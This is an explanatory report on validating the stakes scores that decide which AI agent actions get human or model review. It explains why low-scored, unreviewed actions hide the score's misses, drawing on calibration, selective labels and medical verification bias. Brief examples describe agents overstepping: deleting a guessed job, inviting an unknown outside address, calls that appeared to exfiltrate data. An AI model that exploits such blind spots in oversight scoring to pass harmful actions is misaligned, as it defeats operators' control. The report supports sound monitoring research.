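# Checking Estimates of an AI Action's Stakes Against Realized Harm When Low-Scored Actions Go Unreviewed

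## Background: how AI actions are scored and sorted for review

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that can take actions as well as produce text. It can run commands, edit files, send emails, change database records or make payments. Some of these actions can do harm, so before an action runs, many organisations that use agents estimate how much harm it could cause. They send the actions with high estimates to a reviewer, who may be a person or a second AI model, and let the rest run without review. Anthropic's Claude Code auto mode, OpenAI's Codex Auto-review and Meta's RADAR all work broadly this way in software development.

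A score of this sort is a *stakes estimate*. The operator, the organisation that runs the agent, sets a *review threshold*, and any action that scores above it needs review before it runs. A *low-scored action* falls below the threshold and runs without review. Validating a stakes estimate means comparing it with the harm the action goes on to cause. This is hard because operators examine high-scored actions but rarely examine low-scored ones, so they are likely to miss errors in the low scores.

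### Why people don't approve every action

Volume is one obstacle to replacing scores with human approval of every action. OpenAI's automated monitor for its internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. A trajectory is the whole chain of steps an agent takes on a task, so the number of single actions is higher. At Meta, code changes per developer rose 51% in a year, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80% of that rise to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. The Singapore government's guidance for organisations that deploy agents, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), concludes that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale".

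Human supervision also declines as tasks get more complex. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls (single requests by an agent to use a tool) on the simplest tasks and in 67% of those on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

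The other obstacle is reviewers' attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them.

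An experiment gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic published the result as part of its case for replacing the prompts with an automated check. So 13.6% may well be too low for careful professionals on real projects. The decline over a session fits what Gomes and McPeak describe at Cursor, which also makes a coding agent, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. They write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

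Some users get rid of the prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had given standing approval to every command beginning with "python", which covers nearly anything a program can do. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and automation bias (over-trusting an automated system that has worked well so far). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA addressed automation bias again in its May 2026 update. Scoring actions is a way to ration people's limited attention.

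### From proposed action to review or execution

The generic sequence has four steps.

1. The agent proposes an action, for instance a command with all its details filled in.
2. A scorer assigns the action a stakes estimate. The scorer may be a set of fixed rules, a statistical model trained on past incidents, or a language model that reads the user's request alongside the proposed action.
3. The system compares the estimate with the review threshold.
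4. If the estimate is above the threshold, the system holds the action until a reviewer approves it, blocks it or asks for a change. If the estimate is below the threshold, the system executes the action immediately.

In an incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computing task on a shared cluster of machines. The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Under the sequence above, the query would score low and run at once, because listing jobs changes nothing. The deletion would score high, because it might be impossible to undo and the job might belong to a colleague. A reviewer could then ask the user which job they meant.

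Fixed rules often do most of the sorting before any model computes a score. Claude Code's auto mode first allows tools that cannot change anything, then allows edits to files inside the user's project, and sends the rest to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action. OpenAI uses a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer in which the agent may work freely. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation states that the agent must request approval to cross the sandbox boundary, and that a separate reviewer agent can then decide. An action allowed by a rule has in effect received a low score, even though no model assessed it individually. This report therefore counts it as a low-scored action, and it can still cause harm.

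When Cursor's classifier blocks an action, it returns an explanation, and Gomes and McPeak report that the agent can often find a safer way to continue. The action that eventually runs may then differ from the one that got the high score.

### What goes into the estimate

Nobody can measure harm before it happens, so the scorer has to use *consequence proxies*, measurable features of an action that stand in for the harm it might do. The table lists the common proxies, with an example action at the low and high ends of each.

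| Consequence proxy | Points to low stakes | Points to high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Moving an internal meeting | Permanently deleting records |
| Reading or writing | Looking up a customer's address | Overwriting the address |
| Money involved | Ordering a box of pens | Paying a large invoice |
| Sensitivity of the data | Opening a public web page | Opening a patient's medical file |
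| Contact with outside systems | Running a test in a sandbox | Sending data to another company's service |
| Number of systems touched | Restarting one test machine | Stopping programs on 2,000 machines |
| Tolerance for error in the field | Summarising a meeting | Executing a financial trade |

Most of these features appear in IMDA's list of factors that affect the impact of a failure. IMDA separately lists factors that affect how likely a failure is, such as task complexity. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* has a shorter scheme, with reversibility, the stakes of the action, and the agent's "affordances", meaning what its design enables it to do. Security staff usually call the number of systems touched the blast radius, and Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, includes a question about it.

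Some proxies are machine-readable. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard way for agents to communicate with tools, lets a tool's supplier attach four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. The defaults are pessimistic, so a tool without hints is treated as one that writes, makes destructive changes and interacts with the outside world. The specification requires the receiving software to treat hints as untrusted unless it trusts their source. A scorer that trusted every hint would let a careless or hostile supplier set the stakes estimate for its own tool.

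Even an accurate proxy can mislead, because harm depends on the situation. Gomes and McPeak give the example of a command that runs a script. Its safety depends on what the script contains, so Cursor's classifier can open the file before deciding. Partnership on AI classes scheduling tasks as low-stakes, and IMDA uses an agent that schedules meetings as its example of easily reversed actions. But IMDA also lists booking a medical appointment for the wrong date among the harms that agents can cause, because it may affect the patient's health. A score based only on reversibility would treat the medical booking the same as an office meeting.

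The features then have to be combined into a score, or at least a ranking. Anthropic had its Claude model rate 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents on a scale from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). The ratings were for research and were not used to hold any calls for review. After grouping similar calls, Anthropic found an average of 1.7 for sending meeting reminders, 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications and 4.4 for retrieving patients' medical records. The vast majority of calls were low on the scale, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This pattern makes a review threshold attractive, since an operator can review whatever looks dangerous and leave most of the traffic alone. However, the ratings are a model's judgments. Anthropic compared them with internal data where it could, but privacy rules kept it from inspecting the customers'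 calls by hand. The finding that most agent actions are low-risk therefore rests partly on stakes estimates that themselves need validating.

### Labels and errors

Checking a score requires a *label* for each action, which is the recorded verdict on whether the action was harmful. A label can come from a reviewer, from a later audit, or from an incident that someone has traced back to the action. With labels for everything, an operator could sort the score's mistakes into two groups. A *false negative* is a harmful action that scored below the threshold. A *false positive* is a harmless action that scored above it. *Sensitivity* is the share of all harmful actions that score above the threshold:

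sensitivity = harmful actions above the threshold ÷ all harmful actions

Lowering the threshold sends more harmless actions to review and either raises sensitivity or leaves it unchanged. In published figures for deployed systems, the terms "false negative" and "false positive" sometimes refer to different events. Anthropic, for example, uses "false negative" for a dangerous action that the classifier lets through and "false positive" for a benign action that it blocks, because the classifier takes the reviewer's place.

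Suppose, for example, that an operator's agents propose 100,000 actions. Of these, 10,000 score above the threshold and go to review, and the other 90,000 score below it and run without review. The reviewers stop 400 actions that would have done harm. For simplicity, assume the reviewers make no mistakes, so the other 9,600 high-scored actions are harmless. Among the low-scored actions, 200 are harmful.

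| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored high, reviewed | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Scored low, ran without review | 200 | 89,800 | 90,000 |
| All actions | 600 | 99,400 | 100,000 |

The score's sensitivity is 400 ÷ 600, or about 67%. The other third of the harmful actions, 200 in all, are false negatives and run without review. There are also 9,600 false positives, so reviewers look at 24 harmless actions for each harmful one they stop. The score is still useful, because one high-scored action in 25 is harmful, compared with one low-scored action in 450.

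These proportions are close to those in practice. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions went to review, although the sandbox boundary, not a numerical score, determined which ones. Adams and colleagues explain the aim of Meta's risk score with the example of flagging 10% of code changes and catching 60% of those that cause incidents in live systems.

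The operator, however, cannot fill in the second row of the table, because it knows that 90,000 actions ran but not that 200 of them were harmful. Its review records would look the same if the true number were 20, giving a sensitivity of 95%, or 2,000, giving 17%. An operator who believed sensitivity was 95% might reasonably raise the threshold to save reviewers' time, while one who knew it was 17% would probably stop relying on the score.

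The operator would have trouble learning about the 200, because no reviewer looked at them or labeled them at the time. Some of the harm may surface only much later, as when an attacker exploits a security flaw in code that an agent wrote months before. Even then, people may be unable to trace the harm to the action that caused it. For instance, one agent might make up an inventory figure that leads other agents to order too much or too little.

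## What a stakes estimate claims and which outcomes can test it

The question "How much harm could this action do?" can be read in at least four ways, and an operator has to choose one before checking a stakes estimate against outcomes. Suppose an agent proposes a database migration that would move a company's customer records from one system to another. The migration has a 1% chance of causing a loss. In nine out of ten of those cases, the repairs cost $100,000. In the tenth, the backups are also unusable, and the loss is $1.1 million.

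Let L be the loss in dollars, with L = 0 if the action does no harm. P stands for probability and E for the average over everything that might happen. The score could then mean any of these:

- *Probability of harm*, P(L > 0). For the migration this is 1%.
- *Harm if wrong*, E[L | L > 0], the average loss in the cases where there is one. Here it is 0.9 × $100,000 + 0.1 × $1,100,000 = $200,000.
- *Expected harm*, E[L], which equals the probability of harm times the harm if wrong: 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000.
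- *Worst plausible harm*, the smallest amount w for which P(L > w) is no greater than a small cut-off. With a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, w is $1.1 million.

The last figure depends heavily on the cut-off. It would drop to $100,000 at a cut-off of 1 in 500. This sensitivity is one reason some risk managers prefer the average loss in the worst cases. The next table compares the migration with three other invented actions, each with a single possible loss.

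| Action | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Harm if wrong | Worst plausible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrating the customer database | 1% | $2,000 | $200,000 | $1.1 million |
| Emailing a discount to every customer | 10% | $5,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Paying a large invoice | 0.1% | $500 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Reformatting a sales report | 30% | $30 | $100 | $100 |

An operator with time to review only one of the four actions would pick the report when ranking them by probability, the email by expected harm, the invoice by harm if wrong, and the migration by worst plausible harm.

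Real scores differ in the same way. Anthropic's ratings of tool calls assume that something goes wrong, so they estimate harm if wrong. Adams and colleagues judge Meta's risk score by the share of incident-causing code changes it catches, so that score is closer to a probability of harm.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, compared three of the readings in a simulation of tool-using agents. They estimated harm if wrong by multiplying a fixed severity for each tool by a factor for the size of the action, such as the number of records it touches. Each ranking had the same computing budget and the same set of checks, which ranged from a second look to human approval. Severe failures occurred in 14.75% of runs when actions were ranked by probability of failure, 5.82% when ranked by expected harm and 4.38% when ranked by harm if wrong. Ranking by expected harm led to the lowest total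 harm per run, and ranking by probability led to the highest share of tasks completed. Each ranking therefore did best on the measure closest to what it estimated. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check works, and they warn that the results don't establish how the rules would perform in deployment.

### Why one outcome settles little

Suppose the migration runs and nothing goes wrong. If the score was a 1% chance of harm, the harmless outcome barely counts against it, because a correct 1% estimate means no harm 99 times out of 100. If the score was an estimate of harm if wrong, the outcome is no evidence either way, because a successful migration doesn't show how much harm a failed one would have caused. A single disaster doesn't refute a low estimate of the chance of harm, since events with a 1 in 1,000 chance sometimes happen.

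An operator therefore needs groups of similar actions. If 100 migrations each have a 1% chance of harm, there is a 37% chance that none causes harm. With 300 migrations the chance falls to 5%, so 300 without harm would be decent evidence that 1% is too high. Testing an estimate of harm if wrong takes more data, because only the failures count. At a 1% failure rate, 300 migrations would produce about three failures, and there is a 73% chance that none of the three would be a $1.1 million loss. The operator would then estimate harm if wrong at $100,000, half the true figure. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one $1.1 million loss, it would need about 3,000 migrations.

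These calculations assume that the actions are similar and independent, but neither assumption is safe. A group with an average risk of 1% may consist of many trivial migrations and a few very dangerous ones, and an agent that misunderstands its task may repeat the mistake in its next ten actions. To avoid this dependence, Zhang and colleagues kept only one random action from each run when they calculated how far the observed average loss could lie from the true one. Even with 40,000 such records, all with known outcomes, the margin of error was about 0.010 on a loss scale from 0 to 1, which was two to three times the true average loss among the actions that ran unchecked. Their formula holds for any pattern of losses but is loose when losses are rare. A sharper method would need fewer records, but any method needs a lot of data to measure rare harm.

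### Ranking and calibration

Once an operator has labeled groups of actions, it can check *ranking accuracy*, which is whether harmful actions score higher than harmless ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Calibration* is whether the scores match how often harm occurs. If the scores are calibrated, about 2% of the actions scored at 2% turn out to be harmful.

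The table below splits the 100,000 actions from the earlier example, 600 of them harmful, into four bands by predicted probability of harm.

| Score band | Actions | Predicted harmful | Actually harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 50,000 | 10 (0.02%) | 40 (0.08%) |
| Low | 40,000 | 40 (0.1%) | 160 (0.4%) |
| High | 8,000 | 160 (2%) | 160 (2%) |
| Very high | 2,000 | 240 (12%) | 240 (12%) |

The score ranks the bands correctly, since harm becomes more common with each higher band. It is also well calibrated in the two bands that go to review. In the two bands that don't, harm is four times as common as predicted. An operator who trusted the predictions would calculate a sensitivity of 400 ÷ 450, or 89%, when the true figure is 67%.

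How much this matters depends on how the operator uses the score. If it always reviews the top 10% of actions, a good ranking is enough. If it reviews an action whenever the expected harm is large enough to justify a review, it also needs calibrated scores. Zhang and colleagues' system works the second way. When they halved every estimated probability of failure, the order of the actions stayed the same, but the share of runs with a severe failure rose from 7.0% to 16.6% because fewer checks seemed justified.

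Rescaling can often repair calibration without changing the ranking. The risk scorer in *NEXUS* (2026) rates an agent's plan from features such as whether it includes irreversible steps. A standard rescaling method cut the scorer's calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed rates, by a factor of about 6.5. The data were 428 synthetic cases, so the scorer is now calibrated to a benchmark's rate of unsafe plans, which may be very different from the rate in a real deployment. Ranking and calibration can also conflict. *STARS* (2026) combines a static risk score with one for the particular request. Giving the request score more weight often surfaced more high-risk cases for the same amount of review, but it could make calibration worse.

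Many checks of severity scores test only their order. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other agents with bodies, rates hazards from 1 to 10 by averaging the scores of two language models. People compared 30 pairs of hazards from different severity levels and agreed with the order in 28 of them (93.3%). A third model agreed in 84% of all such pairs. These results reasonably support the ranking, but they don't show whether the scores are the right size. Both checks also compare judgments with other judgments rather than with observed accidents.

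### A label and the harm it stands for

To fill in the last column of the score-band table, an operator would need to know which actions were harmful, but an operator has only labels. The 400 harmful actions in the top two bands never ran, so even there "actually harmful" means that a reviewer judged them harmful.

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a framework for the gap between Y*, the outcome people care about, and Y, the proxy in the data. Y* is often unobservable. For example, courts care about reoffending but record re-arrests, and someone who builds a model to predict medical need may have to use the cost of a patient's care instead. For an AI agent, Y* might be the harm an action caused and Y an incident ticket.

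The framework lists five reasons why Y may be a poor guide to Y*. One is plain measurement error, as when nobody files a ticket for a real loss. The other four arise when a decision affects the outcome, as review does:

- The decision may change the outcome itself, for instance when a reviewer makes an action safer (intervention effects).
- The outcome may be visible only after some decisions (selective labels).
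- Past decisions may have favoured some kinds of case, which then dominate the data (selection bias).
- Facts missing from the data may have influenced both the decision and the outcome (confounding).

Guerdan and colleagues distinguish a *measurement model*, the assumed link between the label Y and the target Y*, from a *prediction model*, which predicts the label. Fresh data can validate the prediction model but not the measurement model, because Y* isn't in the data. Guerdan and colleagues found that 66 of 72 experiments on people who make decisions with AI help treated the label and the target as the same thing.

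They recommend several checks. In the Oracle Test, which they take from earlier work on child welfare, you imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry you. A score that perfectly predicted incident tickets would still miss every harm that nobody reported. Another check is to compare the score with several proxies. An operator could see whether high-scored actions also lead to more emergency fixes, customer complaints and restored backups. If the score tracks only the proxy that its developers trained it on, it probably predicts who files tickets rather than how much harm an action causes.

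### Realized loss, near misses and expert verdicts

Suppose the migration silently drops 5,000 customer records, but an engineer happens to notice within the hour and restores them from a backup. An operator could label this action in three ways.

*Realized loss* is the harm that happened, here an hour of an engineer's time. It's the most direct test of expected harm, and luck averages out over a large group of actions. It can badly mislead for a single action, because an action that avoided harm only by luck looks safe. The rescue also makes the action look safer, which is an intervention effect in Guerdan and colleagues' sense. Some dangerous-looking actions produce no loss because they took place in tests, as Anthropic believes many of the tool calls that appeared to steal data did.

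Realized-harm labels also may not capture the final loss. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) has a model read the log of an agent's run and rate, from 0 to 6, the worst outcome the agent caused, ignoring what the agent only said it would do. In one example, a user asked an agent to schedule lunch with a colleague, and the agent also sent a calendar invitation to an unknown outside address. The correct rating was 4. The log shows that the invitation went out, but not whether anyone lost anything as a result.

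A *near miss* is an action that went wrong but caused little or no loss, thanks to luck or a safeguard. The lost records would count as one. Near misses should be more common than losses, so an operator can learn about the probability of failure sooner by tracking them. Zhang and colleagues define failure similarly: an action fails if it is invalid for the task, the rules or the state of the system, regardless of any loss that results. But near misses are a poor guide to the size of a loss. Counts of near misses also depend on somebody noticing and reporting them, so a team that reports carefully will seem to have a more dangerous agent.

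An *expert verdict* is a specialist's judgment that the action was dangerous. It is the most flexible of the three labels because an expert can judge an action that never ran and consider a worst case that hasn't happened. But it measures only what the expert believes. Experts may rely on the same consequence proxies as the score, so the two can agree even when both are wrong. Experts also make mistakes, though later calculations can partly correct for these if the error rates are known. Knowing the outcome may also sway their judgment. An auditor who learns that a migration lost 5,000 records may find the danger obvious, while one who sees a month of normal operation after an identical migration may call it routine.

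### An example from cardiac arrest

Medicine provides an unusually large test of expert judgments about outcomes that nobody could observe. Many patients remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support, and once the patient dies, nobody can find out whether the patient would have woken up. Similarly, when a reviewer blocks an agent's action, nobody can observe what the action would have done.

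Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, had 38 specialists review 1,431 such deaths at one US centre. The group included patients who died of organ failure or another arrest, since doctors may have held back treatment from them too. Three or four experts reviewed each case by video call, then each privately estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive had treatment continued. The reviews took 1,032 hours of expert time.

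In 36.2% of cases, all the experts put the chance below 1%, a threshold that clinicians had earlier identified as important. In 15.9% they all put it at 1% or more, and in the remaining 47.9% they split. Without the experts' estimates, the data could not rule out that every one of these patients could have recovered, which would raise the share of good outcomes in the whole group from 26% to 86%.

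The experts knew that the patients had died, so hindsight may have lowered their estimates. As a check, Elmer and colleagues mixed in 30 patients who had recovered and concealed their outcomes. The typical estimate for these patients was above 50%, and none was below the "good chance" category of 25% to 50%. The experts also re-rated 34 cases at least a year later and usually gave the same answer. They were evidently consistent and could recognise patients who would recover. But because all 30 concealed cases were recoveries, the check can't show whether the experts were too pessimistic about the patients who died, and Elmer and colleagues say that they could not assess this for most cases. The experts had also trained in hospitals where treatment may be withdrawn after a pessimistic forecast, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the forecast.

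In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these estimates to evaluate models that predict recovery. Their dataset had 1,068 patients with known outcomes and 1,429 with only expert estimates, three to five per patient. They converted the estimates to numbers and averaged them for each patient, but kept the two groups separate in the evaluation because an average of expert opinions is a different kind of label from an observed recovery.

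The table gives the results for three versions of the same neural network. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

| Training | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderate weight on expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
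| Heavy weight on expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The second and third versions also gave extra weight to patients known to have done badly. The three versions are practically identical in ranking but far apart in calibration. On patients whose outcomes are known, the third version's Brier score is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by giving every patient a 50% chance.

The first version has the opposite problem. Its predictions for patients with unknown outcomes differ from the experts' by 41 percentage points on average, mostly because they are higher. The experts may be too pessimistic, but the model is probably too optimistic. More than two thirds of the patients it learned from had recovered, and only 9% of those had been in the deepest category of coma, compared with 67% of the patients with unknown outcomes. Shen and colleagues also tried inverse-probability weighting,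 which gives more weight to known cases that resemble the unknown ones. For another type of model, this reduced the gap only from 40.5 to 39.0 percentage points.

However, close agreement with the experts can be misleading. One of Shen and colleagues' simpler models assumed that no patient with an unknown outcome would have recovered. Its average gap from the experts was 0.140, no worse than the 0.164 of a model trained on the experts' own averages, because most of the experts' estimates were close to zero. An operator could have the same problem with its agents. If auditors call nearly every low-scored action harmless, a score that treats all of them as harmless will agree with the auditors almost perfectly while missing every harmful one.

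## Selective labels: why reviewed actions cannot reveal the score's misses

An operator that gets its labels from review has them only for actions that scored high. These are *selective labels*, which exist only for cases picked out by an earlier decision. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases the defendant. They also proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences between judges.

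To state the problem exactly, let X be the features that the operator records about an action before it runs, such as the command and the tool. The scorer turns X into a score s(X), and t is the review threshold. Y is 1 if the action is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. S is 1 if the operator has a label for the action and 0 if it has none, so the operator knows Y only when S = 1. If every label comes from review, then

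S = 1 when s(X) > t, and S = 0 otherwise.

The operator wants to know the true sensitivity, P(s(X) > t | Y = 1), but it can calculate only P(s(X) > t | Y = 1, S = 1) from its labels. The latter is always 100%, because every action with S = 1 scored above the threshold.

In the example of 100,000 actions, the operator has labels for 400 harmful actions, all of which scored high. It would calculate a sensitivity of 400 ÷ 400, or 100%, when the true figure is 400 ÷ 600, or 67%. A random score would also get 100%, provided reviewers found at least one harmful action. Reviewing the high-scored actions more carefully wouldn't reveal the 200 harmful actions that scored low.

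The operator can still use the labels to judge whether review is worthwhile, given that 4% of high-scored actions are harmful, and to see that the "very high" band contains more harm than the "high" band. But the labels contain no information about the 200 harmful actions below the threshold.

If evaluators fill the gap by counting every unreviewed action as harmless, the calculated sensitivity will still be 100%, and a new score trained on those labels will mostly learn to reproduce the old threshold. Shen and colleagues warn of the same problem in cardiac arrest research. If researchers count every unknown outcome as bad, their models largely learn when doctors used to stop treatment, not which patients could have recovered.

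### Unseen harm and prevented harm

An outcome can be missing for two reasons, which need different remedies. A low-scored action may do harm that goes unlabeled because nobody reviewed the action, or a reviewer may block an action and so prevent any harm it would have done.

The low-scored action is like an untested patient, who either has the disease or doesn't, and a test could settle which. The blocked action is more like a detained defendant, who by definition cannot fail to appear for trial, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out. Whether the defendant would have appeared if released is a *counterfactual outcome*, meaning what would have happened had the judge decided differently.

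Research on selective labels often puts both cases under one definition. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) defines the outcome as what would follow a positive decision, and gives a patient's disease status and the repayment of a loan as examples. The same mathematics applies to both, but a doctor can still test the patient, while a loan that the bank refused has no repayment record.

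An operator of AI agents has both kinds of missing outcome at once:

| Group in the example | Actions | What happened | How to find out whether an action was harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored low, ran without review | 90,000 | Any harm occurred, but has no label | Examine the action and its effects |
| Scored high, reviewer approved | 9,600 | Any harm the reviewer missed occurred | Examine the action and its effects |
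| Scored high, reviewer blocked | 400 | No harm occurred | Estimate what the action would have done |

The score's 200 misses are in the first group, where the harm actually happened and the operator can look for it, though some harms take months to surface and others are hard to trace to an action. The 400 blocked actions are harder to verify because none of them ran, so searching the operator's systems for damage can't show whether reviewers were right to block them. If reviewers were too cautious, and 100 of those actions would have been harmless, the true sensitivity would be 300 ÷ 500, or 60%.

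D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same difficulty at a microlending company that was considering a model to help its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model predicted would default, the company could check repayment records to see which was right. It had no such records for loans that an officer had refused but the model would have approved. An operator that wants to replace its score would be in a similar position. It could go back and examine actions that used to run freely but that the new score flags, but it would not know what would have happened if the new score had let through actions that reviewers blocked.

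Confusing unseen harm with prevented harm can reverse a result. Suppose the operator uses realized losses as labels instead of reviewers' verdicts, and traces all 200 harmful low-scored actions. The 400 blocked actions caused no loss, so they count as harmless, and the calculated sensitivity is 0 ÷ 200, or 0%. The score looks worse as reviewers get better at stopping harm. Guerdan and colleagues cite a similar finding that, in programmes that help people at risk, models trained on observed outcomes systematically underestimate the risk for high-risk people who would respond best to help.

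More expert opinions are also less useful for judging prevented harm. When several auditors disagree about whether a file is corrupted, at least one is wrong, and more evidence can show who. Shen and colleagues note that disagreement about a counterfactual outcome may reflect uncertainty in the outcome rather than error.

### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors and statisticians have studied unseen outcomes since at least the 1970s. Researchers measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing it with a more definitive test, the *reference standard*. The reference standard may be expensive or risky, so doctors often reserve it for patients whose first test was positive. Researchers then miss most of the sick patients whose first test was negative, so they overestimate the first test's sensitivity.

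Its *specificity*, the share of healthy patients who test negative, comes out too low because the count also leaves out most healthy patients who test negative. This error is called *verification bias*. For a stakes estimate, specificity is the share of harmless actions that score below the threshold.

Suppose the operator checks 900 of the 90,000 low-scored actions, and these 900 are typical of the rest. It would expect to find 2 harmful actions and 898 harmless ones. If it simply adds these labels to the 10,000 from review, it gets both measures badly wrong.

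| | Labeled actions only | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 400 ÷ 402 = 99.5% | 400 ÷ 600 = 67% |
| Specificity | 898 ÷ 10,498 = 9% | 89,800 ÷ 99,400 = 90% |

A real heart scan produced a very similar pattern. Doctors use a scan called SPECT to look for coronary artery disease, and the reference standard is angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries that requires a catheter. Patients are more likely to have angiography after a positive SPECT scan. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a study that found a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 13%. By those figures, SPECT would almost never miss the disease but would be very poor at recognising healthy patients. After a correction devised by Begg and Greenes, the figures were 65% and 67%. The corrected figures are also estimates, because they depend on assumptions about why doctors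 chose patients for angiography.

Many operators label a low-scored action harmless if nobody files an incident ticket, which is weaker evidence than a review. Pavlou and colleagues call the medical equivalent *differential verification*, in which patients with positive and negative results get different reference tests. If the test for the negatives is worse, sensitivity and specificity both come out too high. In the running example, tickets might reveal 20 of the 200 missed actions, and the operator would then calculate a sensitivity of 400 ÷ 420, or 95%.

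Pavlou and colleagues report two surveys that measured these effects across published studies. Both used the diagnostic odds ratio, a single number that combines sensitivity and specificity. In one survey, the ratio was 2.2 times as high in studies with differential verification as in other studies. In the other, it was 1.6 times as high, though that result was compatible with no effect. Neither survey found a clear change when some patients had no reference test. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that the errors in sensitivity and specificity may cancel out in the combined number. An operator that publishes one overall accuracy figure could miss the bias for the same reason.

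The direction of the error is less predictable when people choose which negatives to check. In a large study of lung scans for blood clots, 131 patients had a normal or near-normal scan, and 57 of them had angiography. Of those 57, 91% had no clot. The other 74 showed no sign of a clot during a year of follow-up, and including them raises the figure to 96%. The investigators thought the truth was probably closer to 96%. Perhaps doctors had ordered angiography for the patients who worried them most. Similarly, staff who check low-scored actions on a hunch may find more harm than is typical of low-scored actions.

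### Three ways for labels to be missing

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) treats selective labels as a special case of missing data, a problem with a long history in statistics. Statisticians distinguish three types:

- *Missing completely at random.* Chance alone determines which actions get a label. The labeled actions are then representative, and the operator can use them as they are.
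- *Missing at random.* Despite the name, the chance of a label may vary, but only with recorded features: P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1 | X). Among actions with identical features, those with labels are as likely to be harmful as those without.
- *Missing not at random.* The chance of a label also depends on *unobservables*, facts that influenced both the decision and the outcome but are missing from the data.

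When labels are missing at random, *inverse-probability weighting* can correct the bias. It weights each labeled case by one divided by the case's probability of being labeled. Suppose the low-scored actions include 1,000 file deletions, 50 of them harmful, and 9,000 file edits, 90 of them harmful. The overall rate of harm is 1.4%. Staff check a random half of the deletions and a random tenth of the edits, and find 25 harmful deletions and 9 harmful edits. The raw rate among the 1,400 checked actions is 34 ÷ 1,400, or 2.4%, which is too high because staff checked a larger share of the deletions, which are harmful more often. With weights of 2 for deletions and 10 for edits, the estimated number of harmful actions is 25 × 2 + 9 × 10 = 140, which matches the true number.

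Now suppose an engineer chooses the 500 deletions from memory, favouring folders that have no backup. The data doesn't record which folders those are. The engineer finds 45 of the 50 harmful deletions, and the weighted estimate becomes 45 × 2 + 9 × 10 = 180. The weights are correct for deletions as a group, but they don't reflect the engineer's knowledge of which folders lacked a backup. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) makes the general point that adjusting for both recorded and unrecorded features would remove the bias, but the unrecorded ones aren't available to adjust for.

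Human decisions often involve such facts, which D'Amour calls "intangibles". An automated system's inputs are usually known. If the operator logs everything the scorer reads, and the threshold alone determines which actions go to review, no unobserved fact can affect which actions get labels. The labels are therefore missing at random, which seems to make weighting suitable.

### Why a hard threshold defeats weighting

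Weighting also requires *overlap*, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. In symbols, P(S = 1 | X = x) must be greater than 0 for every x that occurs. A hard threshold breaks this condition because the probability below it is 0, so the weight would be 1 ÷ 0. Above the threshold the probability is 1, so every reviewed action has a weight of 1, and weighting leaves the number of harmful actions at 400 and the estimated sensitivity at 100%.

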